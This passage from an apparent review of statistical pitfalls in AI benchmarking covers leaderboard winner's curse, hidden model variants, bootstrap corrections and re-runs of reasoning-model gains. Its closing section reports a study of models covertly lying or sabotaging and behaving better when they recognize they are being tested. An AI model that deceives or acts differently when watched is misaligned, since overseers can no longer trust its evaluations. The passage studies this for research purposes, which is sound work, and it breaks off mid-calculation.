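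The choice of outcome is a bigger concern. OpenAI measured five things, including accuracy and completeness, at each of five stages of the task, which gives 25 comparisons for experts and 25 for students. If the model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the 50 would be significant at 0.05 about 92% of the time. Scores from the same person are correlated, so the real figure would be lower. A reader who sees all 50 can apply Bonferroni's correction and require a p-value of 0.001, but a threshold of 0.05 is too lenient for a reader who sees only the best one.

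Researchers can also choose an outcome after seeing disappointing results. When the primary result was null, Hong's team fitted several Bayesian models that pooled the tasks and picked one by cross-validation. The chosen model estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The paper labels this analysis as post hoc, so a reader can treat it as a hypothesis for the next trial. The team also split the tasks into 22 steps, and people with AI access did better on 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these are not 21 separate successes.

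## Audits of public leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a common test. A company that wants the top place can score several variants of a model in private and publish only the best one. The selection event is having the highest of several scores, since this process doesn't require a significance test. The best of several noisy scores usually overstates the model's true ability because part of its lead is luck, a bias known as the winner's curse.

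Dividing a p-value by α0 does not correct for this. The division describes a team that had one result and would have dropped it for missing a cut-off. A company that picks the best of 27 variants always has something to publish, and the amount of luck in its score depends on the number of variants. Suppose its published lead over a rival has a one-sided p-value of $p$. If it made $k$ independent tries, all with variants exactly as good as the rival, the chance that the best of them would do at least this well is

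$$p_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A lead of 2.61 standard errors has a one-sided p-value of 0.0045. If it was the best of 27 independent tries, the p-value becomes $1-(1-0.0045)^{27}$, or about 0.115. It would be 0.022 after five tries and 0.36 after 100, and it stays below 0.05 only up to 11 tries. The best of 27 variants with no real gain leads by about 2.0 standard errors on average.

Because the company publishes every time, the error rate among published results is the same as the error rate among all results, so no conditioning is necessary. But readers seldom know how many variants there were or how similar they were.

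### Meta's 27 private variants

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings that allow for the strength of each opponent. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces their counts for January to March 2025, in which Google comes second with 10 and Amazon third with seven. (The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* has "one provider" in place of Meta.)

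Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. They first recommend that every score stay public once a provider submits a model, including the scores of private variants. They also suggest limiting the number of private variants, such as to three at a time.

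LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the 27 variants. It says a policy published in March 2024 lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the resulting inflation is small, about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Against an equal opponent, 11 extra points would mean winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. LMArena also objects that a plot showing gains of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary variance.

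The figure of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. The inflation is larger if the company chooses a variant earlier, when fewer votes are in. LMArena mentions a rating of 1069 with a margin of 27 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is 14 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would start out about 28 points too high.

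LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a company has chosen which model to release. Only the old votes are inflated by that choice, so the inflation in the rating halves once there are as many new votes as old. LMArena promised to mark a released model's rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if the provider tested more than 10 models in parallel. A fixed benchmark can't correct a lucky score this way because its questions never change.

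Some of the advantage may be real improvement rather than luck. LMArena points out that a company with 27 different variants may find a better one. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a Llama 4 chatbot optimized for the leaderboard, and that the unoptimized model did much worse there. Correcting for multiple tries would not reveal that the tested model and the released model were different.

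### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants it would take for the published lead to lose significance, without trying to estimate how many there were.

Their null hypothesis concerns the provider and not a single model. If the provider's variants have true scores $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ and a fixed rival has true score $\mu_q$, it is

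$$H_0: \max_{v\le k}\mu_v \le \mu_q$$

or, in words, that none of the provider's variants is truly better than the rival. Rejecting it shows that at least one variant is better, though perhaps not the published one. Yang and Chen prove that the same cut-off also gives at most a 5% chance, overall, of certifying a published model that is no better than the rival. That guarantee averages over which variant wins, so it is not a selective error rate for the particular winner.

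The auditor doesn't know the variants' true scores, so Yang and Chen calculate the p-value for the worst case under the null. They show that this is the case in which every variant's true score equals the rival's, since weaker variants would add less to the maximum.

The variants' scores are also correlated, because they answer the same questions and come from the same base model. Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between two variants' scores and $\rho_b$ the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. Two variants' leads over the rival then have the correlation

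$$r = 1-\frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}$$

and for a published lead of $z$ standard errors the p-value is

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}_H\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^k\right]$$

where $H$ is a standard normal variable and Φ is its distribution function. $H$ stands for the luck that all the leads share. Once $H$ is fixed, the leads are independent, so the $k$th power is the chance that all of them stay below $z$. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one gets above $z$, and the last step averages over $H$. A spreadsheet can do this by evaluating the bracket at a few dozen values of $H$.

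If $r$ is 0, this is the formula for independent tries. If $r$ is 1, the variants are identical and all get the same score, so the p-value needs no correction. If the variants resemble each other no more than they resemble the rival, $r$ is one-half, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score. A lead of 2.61 standard errors then has a p-value of about 0.066 after 27 tries, compared with 0.115 if the tries were independent.

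The lead of 2.61 comes from the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by average score on six benchmarks. That model's correlation with the nearest model from another provider was 0.567. The p-values in this table come from the formula above, and the counts are Yang and Chen's.

| Assumed minimum correlation between variants | p-value with 27 variants | Hidden variants the lead survives | The same, allowing for error in the estimated inputs |
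|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.086 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 0.067 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 0.048 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 0.027 | 165 | 30 |

The third column gives the sensitivity curve's values at four points. The last column is stricter because the auditor must estimate the standard error and $\rho_b$ from the winner's own answers, and those estimates may also favor the winner by chance. With that allowance, the lead survives 27 variants only if every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.849. Yang and Chen measured correlations on comparable scores in 12 public families of related models, and the highest minimum for any family was 0.792.

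The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average. If a provider had 26 near-identical variants and one that differed from them, the average correlation would be high, but the different variant would still give the provider a second chance at a lucky score.

### Which correlation to use

Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and scored them on two benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K has 1,319 problems. The typical correlation between two variants' answers was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions. The correlation between the variants' scores was 0.46 when they used the average of the two benchmark accuracies as the score.

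The leaderboard's ranking depends on an average of benchmark scores, so the second figure is the right one. In an average over $G$ benchmarks, a benchmark with $n_b$ questions and a per-question variance of $\text{Var}_b$ contributes

$$\frac{\text{Var}_b}{G^2 n_b}$$

to the variance of the overall score. The smaller benchmark therefore supplies most of the luck. GSM8K has only 9% of the questions but contributes about 91% of the variance, and the variants' answers to it have a correlation of only 0.40. MMLU contributes the other 9%, with a correlation of 0.94. Weighting the two correlations by their shares gives about 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. Pooling does roughly the opposite and reports the correlation for MMLU.

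This choice can determine whether the leader's margin of 2.61 standard errors is statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.90, the margin would remain significant with more than 165 hidden variants, before any allowance for estimated inputs, but at 0.46 it would remain significant with between 13 and 17.

But the correlation of 0.46 between the variants' scores holds only if the questions are a random sample within each benchmark. If the 57 MMLU subjects are also a sample from a wider range of subjects, the sampling unit is the whole subject, as with the clustered questions in Miller's and Qiu's work, and the correlation rises to 0.92. The same change lowers the top model's lead to 2.53 standard errors and raises the correlation between its score and the rival's to 0.76. Together, these two effects raise the correlation between variants that the lead needs to survive 27 variants from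 0.689 to 0.861, before the allowance for estimated inputs. A reviewer who takes a correlation from another source therefore has to match both the way the leaderboard combines its scores and the population the claim is about.

### 391 of 394 leads had no support to begin with

The number of hidden variants makes no difference for most of the leaderboard, because most leads are not statistically significant even before any correction. Yang and Chen tested all 394 leads of one model over the next on the first version of the leaderboard. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and only three exceeded 1.645, the one-sided cut-off at 0.05.

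That result is less damning than it sounds, because neighbours on a list of 395 models were bound to have similar scores, and few people would have claimed that the model in 212th place was better than the one in 213th. The audit doesn't test whether the leader is better than the model in 50th place, but it does show that correcting for selection matters only for the few leads that are significant before the correction.

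Those three leads belong to the top three models. A reader can use the Bonferroni correction to allow for 27 variants with any correlation, which requires a lead of 2.90 standard errors. Only the second model's lead, at 3.26, meets this threshold. The first model's lead is 2.61, and the third's is 1.81, which would be too small even with three variants. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors also meets the threshold.

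The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena. Nobody knows how many variants providers tested in private for this leaderboard. Public submissions averaged six per organization, and 3.2% of organizations submitted at least 27 models. Yang and Chen treat 27 as a scenario and present no finding about any company's conduct.

The correction is probably near its largest on Chatbot Arena, because different models take part in different contests and so don't share questions that happen to favor them. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the ratings of models from the same provider. The experimental Llama 4 variant led the next model by only 1.0 standard errors, which is not significant even without a correction.

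A reviewer who has only the printed scores cannot draw the curve, because the standard error of the lead and the correlation $\rho_b$ both require the published model's and the rival's answers to each question. When a ranking averages several benchmarks, the reviewer also needs to know which benchmark each question belongs to. A reasonable substitute for $\rho_b$ is 0.50, which Yang and Chen found to be the typical correlation between models from different providers. This is also the value at which Wang's rule for borrowing a standard error works. The reviewer has no such substitute for $\rho_w$, because only the provider has the losing variants' answers.

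The method also assumes that the provider fixed its set of variants before scoring any of them. But developers often score one variant and use the result to design the next. Yang and Chen exclude that case from their guarantee, and none of the leaderboards they audited had the records to rule it out.

### Correcting the scores of the models on the list

The winner's curse can affect a leaderboard even without hidden variants. If 173 systems each enter a benchmark once and publish every score, the top score is still likely to be a lucky one. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how lucky the top score is by re-running the contest on random samples of the tasks.

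Their method is an m-out-of-N bootstrap. From a benchmark of $N$ tasks, it draws $m$ tasks at random with replacement, ranks all the models on those tasks, and records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. After many draws, the estimated inflation of the top score is

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\times\text{average excess of the winner}$$

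Smaller samples are noisier, so the square root scales the result back to the full benchmark. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method allows for any correlation between models.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw $N$ tasks each time. Two models with the same true ability will usually have different observed scores, and an ordinary bootstrap treats that accidental gap as real. As a result, the winner changes too rarely across draws, and the bootstrap underestimates the inflation. In smaller samples, the noise is large compared with such gaps, so near-equal models swap ranks more often.

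In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues, who used this snapshot, estimate that each score is 0.9 points too high and adjust it to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, their adjustment to the top score ranges from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on the 50 instruction-following tasks in LiveBench. It exceeds 1 point on seven of the 14.

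In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers who claim a record should lead by more than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This is slightly unfair to new record-holders, because it subtracts inflation from the new score but not from the previous record, which was also inflated by luck. Still, a sign test supports doubting the seven small increases. An increase of less than 0.9 points on 500 tasks is at most four tasks, so none of the seven could have been significant at 0.05 by itself.

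### How well the bootstrap works

Xu and colleagues checked the adjustment by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They used one half to choose the winner and estimate how much its score was inflated, then scored the same model on the other half. The winner's score had an average error of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 points after it. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because scores from half as many tasks are noisier.

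The adjustment worked less well on some benchmarks than it did on average. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks it fell only from 7.8 to 3.2 points. On the 50 airline tasks in Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the adjustment overshot by 1.6 points.

A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true abilities are known, gave similar results. The winner's score was too high by an average of 1.41 points before the adjustment and 0.21 after it, compared with 0.46 after an ordinary bootstrap. But the typical error of a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the adjustment removes most of the systematic error but not the ordinary sampling noise. The adjusted 78.3% is therefore a fairer estimate than 79.2%, but still uncertain.

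The method can also correct a score that needs no correction. In an example with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60%, the better one nearly always won, and its real inflation was less than 0.01 points. The bootstrap subtracted about 0.18 points anyway. The choice of $m$ matters too. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place is 1.12 points with 268 tasks per draw and 1.91 points with 12. (The two tied leaders get 0.9 because the method averages the adjustments for first and second place.)

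Adding tasks reduces the inflation slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected inflation down to half a point.

A reviewer can't calculate from a printed leaderboard how much the top score is inflated by being the highest of many. Suppose the top 13 systems on SWE-bench Verified were equally good. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so if the scores were independent, the best would be too high by 1.67 standard errors on average, or about 3 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the systems, the inflation would be about 2.1 points, and with a correlation of 0.8 it would be about 1.4. The reviewer can't get the correlation, or the number of systems that are equally good, from the printed scores. A bootstrap can estimate both from the record of every system's result on every task.

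Xu and colleagues correct for luck among 173 published systems, but their method doesn't account for variants that never reached the leaderboard. If a provider picked one of the published systems as the best of 27 variants, its score contains further inflation that the method cannot detect.

### Searching for a good prompt

A developer can run the same kind of contest with a single model by trying many prompts on a set of questions and reporting the best score. The developer may use each result to choose the next prompt, a case that Yang and Chen exclude. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (May 2026), Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues argue that the winning prompt's score doesn't measure what a user wants to know, which is how well the whole procedure of searching for a prompt and then using it would perform on new questions.

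SIREN starts after the prompt search ends. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside a pool of questions that the search never used. SIREN repeatedly splits this pool in two, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted mixture performs. Averaging over the splits gives the estimate, and a bootstrap over questions gives a confidence interval. The interval allows for the chance that a different prompt would have done better on different questions. In experiments with 11 open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using SIREN instead of the winning prompt's score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

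SIREN weights each prompt in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the prompt's score between 0 and 1, and the main experiments set τ to 1. Two prompts that score 80% and 70% then get weights of 52% and 48%, so the reported figure is about 75%. This is close to what a developer would get by picking between the prompts at random, which few developers would do. A smaller τ puts more weight on the best prompt, but the proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't cover choosing the highest-scoring prompt outright. Yang Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can differ from the performance of the prompt that the search returned.

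### When selection protects the auditor

Selection makes a gain look larger when it favours the new model and smaller when it favours the old one. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use the second effect to save money on evaluations.

They consider a team that scores several candidate models on a set of questions, keeps the best as the parent, and trains it further to produce a child. The team then has to decide whether the child is really better. Standard practice is to test both models on new questions, because the parent's score on the old ones is inflated. But the measured gain is the child's score minus the parent's, so on the old questions its error is

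$$\text{error in the gain} = \text{child's luck} - \text{parent's luck}$$

If the parent scored 2 points too high by luck and the child inherits 1.5 points of that luck, the measured gain is half a point too small. This error makes the team less likely to accept a useless update.

Chen and Li prove separately that their test has a low rate of false positives, because a smaller average gain doesn't guarantee one. The test, a one-sided sign test, compares the number of repairs (questions that only the child got right) with the number of regressions (questions that only the parent got right). With 15 repairs and five regressions, for example, the p-value is 0.02.

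The proof depends on how each disagreement between parent and child affected the parent's selection. A regression is a question the parent got right, which helped it win, while a repair is one it got wrong, which hurt its chances. Selecting the winning parent therefore makes a large number of repairs no more likely than it would be without selection. If the child is truly no better, the test accepts it at most 5% of the time, whichever parent won, so the ordinary p-value controls the selective Type 1 error without adjustment. This holds for any correlation between the candidates, provided that each answer is right or wrong and the questions are independent.

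Reusing the old questions also makes the test more sensitive for the same number of new model answers, because the team already has the parent model's answers to them. With 256 old questions and 334 new answers, the team can compare the two models on 295 questions instead of 167. In two experiments that mixed helpful and harmful updates, Chen and Li's procedure gave accuracy 1.9 and 16.8 percentage points higher than always accepting the update. Chen and Li did not show that it was more accurate than a test on new questions with the same number of new answers.

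The theorem requires the team to have settled the recipe for each child before scoring the parents. If the team trained several children and kept the one that did best on the old questions, selection would favour the child too, and the theorem's protection could be lost. The same ambiguity arises when a new model beats a leaderboard's previous leader. The old leader's luck makes the lead look too small, but if the new model's developer picked it from many candidates, its own luck makes the lead look too large. An auditor who knows only that the old leader was selected can rely on the ordinary p-value, but one who suspects that the new model was selected too needs an estimate of $k$.

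### What each method assumes and needs

| Method | What it assumes | Data it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for $k$ independent tries | A known number of independent tries | The p-value of the lead, and $k$ | A corrected p-value |
| Yang and Chen's curve | A set of variants fixed in advance, and a minimum correlation between them | Two models' answers to every question | The number of hidden variants the lead survives |
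| Xu and colleagues' bootstrap | Independent tasks and no hidden variants | Every model's result on every task | A corrected score |
| SIREN | A finished search and a frozen shortlist | The shortlist's results on questions the search did not use | An interval for a weighted mixture of prompts |
| Chen and Li's test | A parent chosen for its top score, and an update planned beforehand | The numbers of repairs and regressions | A valid ordinary p-value |

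Only the first and last rows need figures that a paper could print in a single line. Chen and Li's test uses the two counts from an ordinary paired comparison, which papers usually omit. The first row needs $k$, which a leaderboard could require providers to declare. Yang and Chen recommend this, along with a record that the provider fixed its variants before seeing any scores.

Without either disclosure, a reviewer can still test a large lead by taking a standard error from another source and multiplying the p-value by an assumed number of variants. In the earlier example of 84% against 78% on 500 questions, Wang's rule gives a lead of 3.4 standard errors and a one-sided p-value of about 0.0003. Multiplying by 27 gives 0.008, and the lead would stay significant at the 0.05 level with up to about 160 variants, however similar or different the variants were. If the true standard error were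 20% larger, the p-value after 27 variants would be 0.06.

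## Re-runs of published gains and checks on safety improvements

A reviewer who calculates a selective p-value has to assume a screen and a standard error, and either assumption may be wrong. Running the experiment again produces a result that didn't have to pass a screen, so it can show whether the correction was in the right direction.

### Sixty-eight psychology results

The most systematic check comes from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies published in three journals in 2008. Of the original results, 91 were significant at 0.05. In 64% of the replications, the researchers found no significant effect in the original direction.

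Hung and Fithian (2019), in *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment*, used only the original papers to estimate how many of the 68 significant results that claimed an effect in one direction had the direction wrong. They divided each p-value by 0.05 to get a selective p-value, which has at least an even chance of being above 0.5 if the claimed direction is wrong. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many claims are wrong. There were 11, so the estimate is 22 of 68, or 32%, with an upper confidence bound of 47%.

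The replications provide a second estimate by the same logic. The effect was in the opposite direction in 16 of the 68, and doubling that count gives an estimate of 32, or 47%, with an upper bound of 63%.

The two estimates are compatible, differing by little more than one standard error, but 68 studies are too few for a demanding test. They also measure slightly different things, since the first concerns the direction of the effect in the original experiment and the second concerns its direction in a new experiment with other participants. Among the 33 results with original p-values below 0.005, the estimates are further apart, at 7% and 36%. Hung and Fithian consider the 36% figure too noisy to support a conclusion. A gap in that direction would still make sense, because dividing by 0.05 corrects for the luck that got a result published but not for anything peculiar to the original experiment.

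They also tested whether the original study and its replication had the same true effect in each of 46 pairs. If every replication had been exact, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly. Before correcting for the screen, 39% did, and after correcting for it, 15% did. Selection therefore accounts for about 70% of the disagreement above the expected 5%.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. If every true effect equaled one standard error and journals published only significant results, fewer than 1% of the published results would have the wrong direction, yet about 83% of exact replications would fail to reach significance. *Time to adjust* (2020) reports that 90 of 190 replications in six psychology projects had p-values below 0.05. The other 100 don't by themselves prove that the original results were wrong.

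The correction assumes that a p-value of 0.04 was as likely to be published as one of 0.001. Hung and Fithian saw no pile-up of p-values just below 0.05, which p-hacking might have produced.

### Re-running reasoning models

For AI, the closest equivalent is *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). They re-ran openly available models on mathematics tests, including AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40.

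They first ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the spread between high and low runs, because the standard deviation on 30 fixed questions can't exceed about 9 points if the answers vary independently. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME'24 is mostly between 3 and 7 points. Moving one model between computer clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

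They then scored the models under one standard set-up, with ten seeds on each small test. Several of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, and were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Dang and Ngo spent about $42 training three of these, called Open-RS, and described them in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025). The table compares gains over the starting model, in points. The published gains use the scores Dang and Ngo printed for all five models.

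| Model | AIME'24, published | AIME'24, re-run | AMC'23, published | AMC'23, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +7.1 | +3.5 |
| Open-RS2 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +17.1 | +1.5 |
| Open-RS3 | +17.9 | +1.0 | +9.6 | −2.3 |
| STILL-3 | +3.7 | +6.0 | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +14.3 | +8.3 | +10.7 | +4.7 |

The two gains that shrank most, 17.9 and 17.1 points, are the two in the Open-RS paper's abstract. DeepScaleR's gains also shrank but did not disappear. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that, of the models trained this way from the same starting point, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests.

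Other published gains held up better when re-run. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains when it started from models without the earlier reasoning training, and training on worked solutions from larger models helped consistently. The Open-RS result therefore shows what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Two headline gains, corrected and re-run

Dang and Ngo report that Open-RS2 raised the AMC'23 score from 62.9% to 80.0%, but they give no standard error. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 9.9 points and a p-value of 0.085, so the gain would have failed a screen at 0.05. Wang's rule for borrowing a paired standard error gives 7.1 points. The table uses Wang's rule for both headline gains and assumes the same threshold.

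| | Open-RS2 on AMC'23 | Open-RS3 on AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 62.9% to 80.0% | 28.8% to 46.7% |
| Borrowed standard error | 7.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Ordinary p-value | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Selective p-value | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Gain in the re-run | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard error of the re-run gain | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |

(The last row comes from the spread between seeds, so it covers only these questions.)

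Both gains look significant before the correction but unconvincing after it, and neither replicated in the re-run. For AMC'23, the truncated-normal estimate of the true gain is about 3 points, much closer to the re-run result than the published 17.1.

This is encouraging, but the assumed screen is wrong. Dang and Ngo ran no significance tests and reported all 15 scores for three models on five tests, including a gain of only 0.3 points. They selected results by choosing which numbers to put in the abstract. They also tracked AMC'23 scores during training and kept an early checkpoint of each model, from before performance declined. A Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons raises the one-sided p-value for the AMC'23 gain from 0.008 to 0.12. Allowing for the choice of checkpoint would raise it further, but they don't report how many they compared.

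In the re-run, the new model averaged 73.0% instead of the published 80.0%, and the starting model averaged 71.5% instead of 62.9%. Of the published 17.1-point gain, 7.0 points came from a high score for the new model and 8.6 from a low score for the starting model, leaving a gain of 1.5 points.

Luck could easily explain the 7.0 points, since the standard deviation between single runs of Open-RS2 is 5.7 points. All six Open-RS scores on the two small tests are possible for a single run (80.0%, for example, is 32 right out of 40). This would be very unlikely if the scores were averages, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 runs for these models.

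Luck is unlikely to explain the other 8.6 points. On a 40-question test, a score of 62.9% must be an average of at least six runs. Dang and Ngo took that score from earlier papers, so the gap probably comes from a difference in how the two models were tested.

On AIME'24, the starting model's score barely changed in re-runs, but Open-RS3's published 46.7% is 3.7 standard deviations above its re-run average. One lucky run would rarely score that high, so the gap more plausibly comes from picking the best of several checkpoints, along with differences in hardware or settings.

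A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a gain too quickly. DeepScaleR's AIME'24 gain is only 1.6 standard errors if the reviewer uses the borrowed standard error for single answers, but its developers averaged 16 runs. With the run-to-run variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, and 16 runs of each model, the gain is about 7 standard errors on these 30 questions. A reviewer therefore needs the number of runs as well as the number of questions.

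### Training the model again

All these re-runs scored existing models. A claim about a training method also depends on the random seed used in training, which affects the order of the data and the starting values of some parameters.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error. If this compares standard deviations, the full standard error is about 2.2 times the sampling error. By the earlier calculation, a team and a reviewer who both ignored the variation between runs would then accept more than 40% of the useless changes that passed the screen, even with selective p-values.

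*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the true gain, the number for each method is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If σ is 5 points and the gain is 2 points, each method needs about 100 runs for an 80% chance of significance at 0.05, and about 190 for an 80% chance of a selective p-value below 0.05. Few teams can afford that many training runs, so a 2-point gain from a single run is weak evidence for the method, however many questions the benchmark has.

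*MedForge-RSI* (2026), which studies a system that learns to detect faked medical images, gives an example of a lucky seed. Its best configuration scored 87.0, but two further runs scored 76.5 and 74.5. The paper concludes that the average of 79.3 is no better than a control that did no learning. That average is still biased upward because it includes the run that first attracted attention. The two new runs average 75.5, about 4 points below the control.

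The paper treats a second configuration, which scored 86.5 and 81.5, as a genuine improvement of 4.5 points. If the researchers repeated it because it first scored 86.5, only the 81.5 is free of selection bias, and that score is 2 points above the control.

In *Phantom Gains*, Cheng Xu, Nan Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own answers and put an untrained copy through the same evaluations to measure how much results change without training. On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer to each, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and lose nine between two evaluations. Sending the requests one at a time instead of in batches reduced the share of changed results from 8% to 2%.

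For one self-training method, the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds, so a single run could have shown either a net gain or a net loss.

Researchers can use an untrained control to estimate the chance of a false result without a formula, but they need many comparisons with the control to compute a selective p-value. Cheng Xu and colleagues had 110 for one of their tests, from only 11 separate evaluations. Only five or six of the 110 would pass a 0.05 screen by chance, too few to show how unusual a published result is among those that pass.

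### Errors that more runs do not remove

The low AMC'23 baseline is part of a wider problem. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most substantially underreported the starting model's score. They report that in several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and ways of extracting answers could produce the same gains without training.

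Repeating such a comparison would only make the false gain look more certain. Suppose a poor prompt lowers the starting model's score by 8 points and the standard error is 1 point. The gain is 8 standard errors, and its selective p-value is practically zero. The p-value correctly shows that the two scores differ, but the prompt caused the difference.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found weak baselines behind 79% of the claims of superiority in their field and repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods. In nine of the ten, the stronger method was at least 100 times faster than the original baseline, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

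A common fault was to compare the speed of a very accurate standard method with that of a less accurate machine-learning method. Standard methods can run much faster if the user accepts less accuracy, so a fair test compares speed at equal accuracy or accuracy at equal speed. A reviewer can check whether the comparison was fair from the description of the experiment, and should do so before calculating any p-value.

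The choice of questions can mislead in a similar way. In the re-runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the model LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME'24, compared with 20.7% for its starting model. That gain is more than 6 standard errors, calculated from the spread between runs. On AIME'25, the next year's test, LIMR scored 7.8% and its starting model scored 8.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret results like this as overfitting to the older test. Alternatively, because AIME has only 30 questions a year, the 2024 questions may have suited LIMR by chance. The spread between seeds can't distinguish between these explanations. LIMR's gain in benchmark accuracy is real, but the second test provides no evidence of a gain in generalized accuracy.

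### A safety improvement too large to be luck

Some safety improvements are so large that the correction makes no practical difference. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on models that secretly pursue their own goals. The researchers tried to reduce covert actions, such as lying or sabotage, with "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from around 13% of tests to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's report on the study.

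If each rate came from 1,000 independent trials, the drop in covert actions would be 11.6 standard errors, with an ordinary p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Dividing by 0.05 gives a selective p-value of 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Even with only 100 trials each, and 13 covert actions before training and none after, the exact selective p-value would be 0.009.

The researchers grouped the trials into 26 evaluations, so the trials were not all independent. A cautious reviewer could count each evaluation once and check only whether the rate fell. If it fell in at least 22 of the 26, a sign test would still give a selective p-value of 0.018 or less. Luck and selective publication are therefore unlikely to explain a drop this large.

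Results from smaller safety tests are less trustworthy. Cheng Xu and colleagues found an apparent 10-point fall in a model's refusals after self-training, but it was an artifact of using too few prompts. A test of that size could also show a false improvement.

### Better behaviour or recognition of the test

A tiny p-value shows that the training changed how o3 behaves in these tests, but users care about how it behaves elsewhere. The Decoder reports that the models often recognized in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and that the researchers showed this recognition lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its actions have real consequences.

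A simple calculation limits how much recognition could explain. Let $r$ be the share of tests that the trained model recognizes. The overall rate of covert actions is 0.4%, so the rate in unrecognized tests can be at most

$$\frac{0.4\%}{1-r}$$

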